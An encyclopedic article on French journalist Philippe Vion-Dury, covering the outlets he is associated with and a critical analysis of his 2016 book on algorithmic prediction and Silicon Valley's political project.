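# Philippe Vion-Dury: French technology journalist, author and magazine editor

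## Career in journalism, from Rue89 to Socialter and after

Philippe Vion-Dury, born in 1990, is a French journalist and author who writes about the politics of digital technology. He spent several years researching *La nouvelle servitude volontaire* (2016), a book on what he sees as Silicon Valley's political project. He was 25 or 26 when the book came out, so he must have begun the research in his early twenties.

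Vion-Dury is associated with the news site Rue89, the magazine Socialter and the ecological quarterly Fracas. The sources cited here give background on these outlets but do not confirm his training, his role or dates at any of them, or the post he holds as of December 2026.

Rue89 was one of the first French pure players, or news outlets founded online with no parent print publication. Former journalists from the left-wing daily Libération launched it in May 2007. It drew national attention at once by reporting that a French newspaper had suppressed a story about President Nicolas Sarkozy, and a year later it had raised €1.1 million from investors, according to *French pro-am news website Rue89 gets million euro investment*. In December 2011 the Nouvel Observateur group announced that it was buying the whole company, valuing it at €7.5 million. By 2012 the site had 24 staff, 17 of them journalists,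 according to media scholar Nikos Smyrnaios (2013) in *Les pure players entre diversité journalistique et contrainte économique*.

The site's journalists looked to readers for subjects that had not yet surfaced elsewhere, and usually did not compete with larger outlets to be first on the day's main stories. Readers also sent in accounts of their own lives, which the editors checked and reworked before publishing. Blandine Grosjean, a deputy editor, explained this method at a masterclass that WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, wrote up after the sale. She also said that the new owners "never interfere in the site's content" and had left Rue89 less "economically fragile". She was less neutral on the first point because she was talking about her own employer, but the second is easier to believe, since Rue89 had lost about €400,000 in 2011 on revenue of €2 million.

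Advertising brought in most of that revenue, so the site needed traffic, and more than 40 per cent of its audience arrived through Google's services. According to Smyrnaios, specialists came in every year to train the journalists to write headlines and choose keywords that would rank well in searches, and Google's representatives met with the site to demonstrate new products. Both deputy editors regularly used Chartbeat, a subscription service that shows in real time how many people are on a site, what they are doing there and where they came from.

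Socialter started out much friendlier to business. One of its founders, Olivier Cohen-de Timary, had worked in investment banking and private equity before taking an interest in social entrepreneurship in France, Brazil and India. A contributor's note, nonfiction.fr's *Olivier Cohen-de Timary*, describes Socialter.fr as a non-profit association that promoted social innovation through social media. The magazine launched in October 2013. A company profile, Motherbase's *Socialter* (2022), still describes it as a showcase for "businesses, changemakers and technologies that have a positive impact on the world". The profile also has a quite different slogan directly above that description, "Critique radicale et alternatives" (radical criticism and alternatives), which the magazine was still using in November 2026.

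The profile gives no date for the change. One clue is Socialter's ninth special issue, published on 5 December 2020 with the philosopher Baptiste Morizot as guest editor-in-chief. It started from the idea that the conflict between nature and culture might be settled by giving up the idea of nature altogether. On this view, people need to renew their ties with the living world that made them, and keep it habitable for humans, rather than "reconnect" with something outside themselves. The issue's stated hope was to see a "culture of the living" emerge in France. This is very different from a showcase for companies, which suggests that the change had happened, or was well under way, by the end of 2020. But a single issue run by a guest editor can't date the change for the magazine as a whole.

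In an appeal for donations, Socialter describes its editorial line as "critical and engaged" and says that it wants politics to take ecological questions seriously. It says it needed the money because printing and energy costs had risen, fewer people were visiting newsstands, and the editors wanted to hold down the cover price. The magazine now publishes six issues a year, and subscribers can add two special issues.

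Socialter still covers technology, mostly as an environmental and political problem. At the end of November 2026 its home page, *Critique radicale et alternatives*, featured a map of local resistance to data centres in France and an article on the helium shortage that was troubling chip makers, alongside articles on the COP31 climate summit and on fossil-fuel companies that use private arbitration against governments. The same month Socialter's editors (2026) were taking advance orders for an illustrated notebook with portraits of thirty forerunners of today's ecological and social struggles. They include critics of technology in that tradition, along with trade unionists, ecofeminists and anarchists. Criticism of Silicon Valley like that which Vion-Dury published in 2016 would fit well in this magazine, much better than in the one that set out to celebrate changemakers.

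Fracas is newer and has a narrower subject, ecological struggles. According to makesense's employer profile, *Fracas*, it is an independent cooperative that sells a quarterly through bookshops and other outlets and posts videos on social media. *Liste des publications*, by the researcher Benjamin Ferron (2026), lists a 2024 item whose title describes Fracas as a "nouvelle revue écolo" (new green review), which suggests it launched that year or shortly before.

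## The 2016 book on Silicon Valley's political project

Vion-Dury's 2016 book, *La nouvelle servitude volontaire* ("the new voluntary servitude"), is subtitled "an investigation into Silicon Valley's political project". FYP éditions, of Limoges, published the 255-page book. An unsigned summary in the French defence ministry's library catalogue outlines its argument, and *La sommation technologique*, by the researcher and essayist Regnauld (2026), describes how it ends. Neither source describes the evidence Vion-Dury collected, so readers can use them to judge his reasoning but not his reporting.

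### The argument

Vion-Dury starts from algorithmic prediction, the use of software to estimate from data what a person will do or need, so that an institution can act on the estimate. According to the summary, the practice is spreading through health care, policing and security, recruitment, insurance, and access to information and finance. In each of these fields, someone has to make decisions about people without knowing how things will turn out, such as whether an insurance customer will fall ill or a job applicant will do good work.

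According to the book's summary, the spread of prediction changes people's relation to the world and clashes with principles on which modern societies rest, such as equality, privacy, freedom to choose, creativity, diversity and the desire for emancipation. Courts can enforce equality and privacy, but not a desire for emancipation. So a company could obey every law on discrimination and personal data and still, in Vion-Dury's view, do harm. That makes his complaint broader than the usual one about privacy, and harder to prove.

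Vion-Dury holds Silicon Valley companies mainly responsible for a world in which algorithms assist, manage and constantly assess people in most areas of their lives. He attributes to these companies a "projet politique global" (an overall political project) to control individuals economically and socially. He advises readers to recognise the pressure to let themselves be helped and guided, and to resist it while they still can.

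Most of this is about effects, but the accusation of a political project needs evidence of intent, because a company can end up with control over people simply by selling a product that banks, police forces and employers find useful.

### From data to a decision

A loan application shows how prediction can do the harm that Vion-Dury describes. Credit is one of the fields he lists, but the example comes from the legal scholar Antoinette Rouvroy's *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* (2016). A lender would once have looked at the applicant's job, finances and family. With enough data, it can look instead at the default rate among people who live in the same kind of neighbourhood, shop in the same kind of store or visit the same kind of online forum. These traits have no obvious link to whether the applicant can pay, but the lender can use them if they correlate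 with default, even if nobody knows why they do.

In an invented example, 5 per cent of a lender's past borrowers defaulted, but 12 per cent did among the 2,000 whose neighbourhood and shopping resemble an applicant's. The lender refuses anyone whose group has a default rate above 10 per cent, so it refuses her, although 1,760 of those 2,000 people repaid and her own income never entered the calculation. The rule may well be profitable, since her group defaults at more than twice the usual rate. But the lender will never find out whether she would have repaid, because it did not lend to her.

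Other data can be used in the same way. The online review La Vie des idées (2018) describes a lender that takes into account how often people use the health system, or the crime figures for the area where they live. It also describes a search engine whose hidden criterion keeps someone from seeing a job offer, so that person never receives a refusal they could contest.

Rouvroy's examples also show why equality is on the list. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, software that learns from those records will produce a profile of the high performer that favours men, making an old prejudice look like a fact. The city of Boston developed an application called Streetbump, which used location data from residents' phones to detect where people swerved around holes in the road, so that it could fill them. People in poor districts had fewer smartphones, so their districts got fewer repairs, without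 anyone having to intend it. In insurance, the danger is to solidarity. Insured people used to share the cost of bad luck, but an insurer that believes it can calculate each person's "real cost" in advance has less reason to make them share it.

Rouvroy calls this algorithmic governmentality, a term she developed with the philosopher Thomas Berns for governing through statistical profiles instead of laws or debate. A law forbids an act but leaves people able to commit it. If they do, a judge hears the case, and someone can argue that the law is a bad one. Algorithmic governmentality works by what Rouvroy calls pre-emption, which means arranging matters so that something merely possible becomes either certain or impossible. Nobody disobeys, so there is no trial and no occasion to dispute the rule. The refused borrower, for example, has broken no rule and has none to read.

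Rouvroy's account also makes the vaguer items on Vion-Dury's list somewhat more concrete. She thinks people develop a will of their own partly by putting their wishes and reasons into words, for themselves and for others. Software that reacts to their clicks before they have formed a wish takes away a chance to do this. The argument is persuasive for a feed of recommended videos, but less so for a loan, where the applicant knows what she wants and the problem is that she can't get it.

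A simpler doubt is whether the predictions are any good. PredPol, a Californian start-up, sold American police forces software that was supposed to show where the next crimes would occur. In *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, the sociologist Bilel Benbouzid (2016) concluded that the company owed its success more to marketing than to accurate prediction. He relied on the seismologist who had developed the algorithm, who examined it more closely and found that it fell far short of its promoters' claims.

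Vion-Dury's objection to predictive tools does not depend on whether they work. Regnauld reports that the closing pages of the book separate two kinds of criticism. Functionalist criticism is about systems that do not work well or that people will not accept. Normative criticism is moral, and rests on ideas of justice, autonomy and the good life. Someone who objects to PredPol only because it fails to predict crime has no objection left once a better product arrives, while a moral objection still applies. Vion-Dury puts his hopes in normative criticism. Regnauld uses the distinction in 2026 to argue that critics of AI who rely on the claim that it does not work have already partly lost their relevance.

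### Does voluntary servitude fit?

The book's title echoes Étienne de La Boétie's *Discours de la servitude volontaire*, written in the sixteenth century, when he was probably 16 or 18. La Boétie wondered how one man, with two eyes and two hands like everybody else, could keep a whole people in subjection. He answered that a tyrant's power comes from his subjects' obedience and lasts because they go on serving him.

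Several critics of digital technology were using the phrase "voluntary servitude" in 2016, among them Marc Dugain and Christophe Labbé in *L'homme nu*. In *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information*, the philosopher Éric Fourneret (2016) asked whether they were justified in using it. He takes three elements from La Boétie (habit, entertainment, and the subjection of some people by others) and looks for each in the way people use digital tools. He does not mention Vion-Dury's book, but his test applies to it.

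Habit fits best. La Boétie thought that the first generation under a tyrant submits to force, while those born later serve without regret because they have known nothing else. Fourneret observes that nobody forces anyone to own a smartphone, but people now use one for their train tickets, bank accounts, health data and friendships, and living without one has become almost impossible. Entertainment also fits fairly well. La Boétie described theatres, games and gladiators as bait that led ancient peoples to give up their liberty. Fourneret compares them with social networks, where people show themselves at their best, receive praise, and give the networks' owners something to sell.

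La Boétie's idea that subjects hold one another down is harder to apply to Fourneret's examples. La Boétie's tyrant depends on four or five men who hold the country for him, and on many more who put up with their own masters because they have someone beneath them and expect to profit from it. Fourneret points to the power of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, and to tracking chips that could give companies and the police information about people's habits. In these examples a few people watch many, and Fourneret gives little evidence that Facebook users hold one another down in the hope of profit.

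He is more convincing on how consent works. A traveller who books a shared car ride through BlaBlaCar saves money and, in Fourneret's account, gives the company a lot of information about how she lives, which it sells to other businesses. She feels in control because she chose the ride, but she didn't think about what led her to want the service or where the information would go. For Fourneret, this feeling of control is probably the most essential point about digital servitude.

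He also limits the comparison, saying that the large technology firms are not bloodthirsty tyrants and that their tools do real good. Doctors can monitor patients with diabetes or heart failure remotely, and floor sensors can detect when an elderly person falls. He calls digital technology a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for both a remedy and a poison, and says the problem is how people use it, not the tools themselves. He recommends education in critical thinking.

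La Boétie's explanation of power by consent is also harder to apply to Vion-Dury's examples than to Fourneret's. Fourneret's are mostly phones, social networks and cheap travel, which people take up because they like them. Vion-Dury's include policing, recruitment and insurance, where people seldom choose to have software assess them. A job applicant who refuses the assessment loses the job. And if Rouvroy is right about pre-emption, governing by profile is attractive mainly because it doesn't require anyone's agreement. An author who wants to use both La Boétie's idea and Rouvroy's has to explain how they fit together.

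Vion-Dury could best reply that people consent earlier, when they hand over data to services they enjoy, and that institutions then use such data to judge them. The summary stresses the pressure to accept help and guidance, which suggests that he had this acceptance in mind. The reply is reasonable, but it makes resisting alone look ineffective. In the loan example, the application failed because of other borrowers' records, so the applicant could have stayed off every social network and still been rejected because of their street. Refusal would have to be collective to have much effect. That is closer to La Boétie's argument, in which a tyrant does not fall because one subject stops serving him.

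Philosophers have continued to use the idea. In *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, published in the Revue politique et parlementaire, Thierry Ménissier (2021) used La Boétie's concept to describe what may weaken political freedom in a society that runs on digital networks and calculation. Ménissier warns that the idea is not yet entirely stable, because scholars are only beginning to describe the new forms of digital power and the concept of freedom is itself changing.

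### One political project, or several?

The book's boldest claim is that Silicon Valley has a political project at all. Vion-Dury's accusation is against the companies, whose leaders make plans, so it is compatible with one reason for doubt that Rouvroy gives. She writes that algorithms have no political programme, make no plans and take no decisions, and that they optimise whatever state of affairs the data record, fair or not.

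Regnauld, who is not discussing Vion-Dury, writes that the technology sector is not ideologically uniform and that its reactionary wing is one tendency among others. In *L'avenir du technofascisme*, the journalists Hadjadji and Tesquet (2026) see an unexpected convergence around Donald Trump between reactionaries and believers in new technology. They think the two groups are united by common enemies, including democratic institutions and international law, rather than by common principles. If they are right, it is doubtful that all of Silicon Valley shares a political project.

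Smyrnaios provides evidence on the other side in *La nouvelle bourgeoisie issue de la Silicon Valley*, describing an industry elite that shares a faith in merit bordering on social Darwinism, a conviction that technology is bound to do good, and tolerant, liberal views on social questions. This shared culture falls short of a plan to control people. It also fits poorly with the authoritarian turn that Regnauld, Hadjadji and Tesquet described in 2026. Either the elite has changed its mind since Smyrnaios wrote, or different parts of it have become prominent.

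Perhaps the best defence of Vion-Dury comes from Regnauld. Writing about the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025, where the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, attacked European regulation, Regnauld argues that the clash hid a deeper agreement, because everyone there wanted to digitise everything, whatever the consequences. People can disagree about immigration, marriage and the state and still all want more data and more automated decisions. On this reading, the "project" is a direction in which many separate interests push. That claim is easy to believe, but the stronger version, that the companies knowingly set out to control individuals, would need documents or testimony from inside them.

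The defence has a drawback, however, because the French government was also at that summit. Regnauld warns that complaints about American technological "colonisation" can lead the French to think that the problem comes from abroad, and he points to a 2024 speech in which Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, used the word "simplification" 24 times while presenting AI in public administration. A book about Silicon Valley runs the same risk. In several of the fields Vion-Dury lists, policing above all, a state decides whether to buy the software.

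Transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death, is another possible shared project. The catalogue summary does not mention it, so it doesn't show what Vion-Dury thinks of the movement. An article on artificial intelligence in La Vie des idées (2025) calls transhumanist discourse the main ideology of Silicon Valley and names the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Fourneret also mentions Kurzweil's Singularity University in California and its interest in creating an intelligence greater than the human one. Smyrnaios, however, leaves transhumanism out when he sums up the elite's beliefs. Vion-Dury's case about prediction does not depend on how central transhumanism is to Silicon Valley, because a bank can use credit-scoring software without having any view on the movement.

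### The book ten years on

Regnauld, a critic of technology, still found the book useful in 2026. Regnauld cites its closing pages without disputing them, and quotes Vion-Dury's hope that normative criticism will make people aware of how technology alienates them and give them "le goût du combat" (a taste for the fight) for a humane and decent society. None of the sources cited here is a review of the book, and none records anything Vion-Dury has said about AI since it was published.

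Some of his worries about the police have come true. According to Regnauld, citing a March 2026 investigation by the news site Disclose, French officers already have facial recognition on their phones and use it illegally. In the United States, immigration agents use it in the street every day. This supports his general fear of constant mass surveillance more than his specific claim about prediction, because officers can use facial recognition to identify someone but not to predict what that person will do.

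The claim about willing acceptance has held up better. Regnauld notes that the French are among the world's most active users of generative AI, while companies are also building it into services that people already use. Vion-Dury's title describes this mixture of choice and pressure, which are hard to separate here. Some people are also resisting AI. One activist group counted about fifteen local campaigns against data centres in France in December 2025, and translators, designers and teachers have opposed the use of AI in their work.

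Regnauld doubts that such resistance is enough, and is more specific than Vion-Dury's summary about what should come next. He wants trade unions, public services and local authorities to have a say in the design and use of technology. He also wants a right to leave some activities undigitised or to reverse their digitisation, and democratic control of the infrastructure that society keeps. These measures would also address the refused borrower's problem better than a call to personal resistance, since she cannot opt out of her neighbours' data but could join others in demanding a rule against using it.
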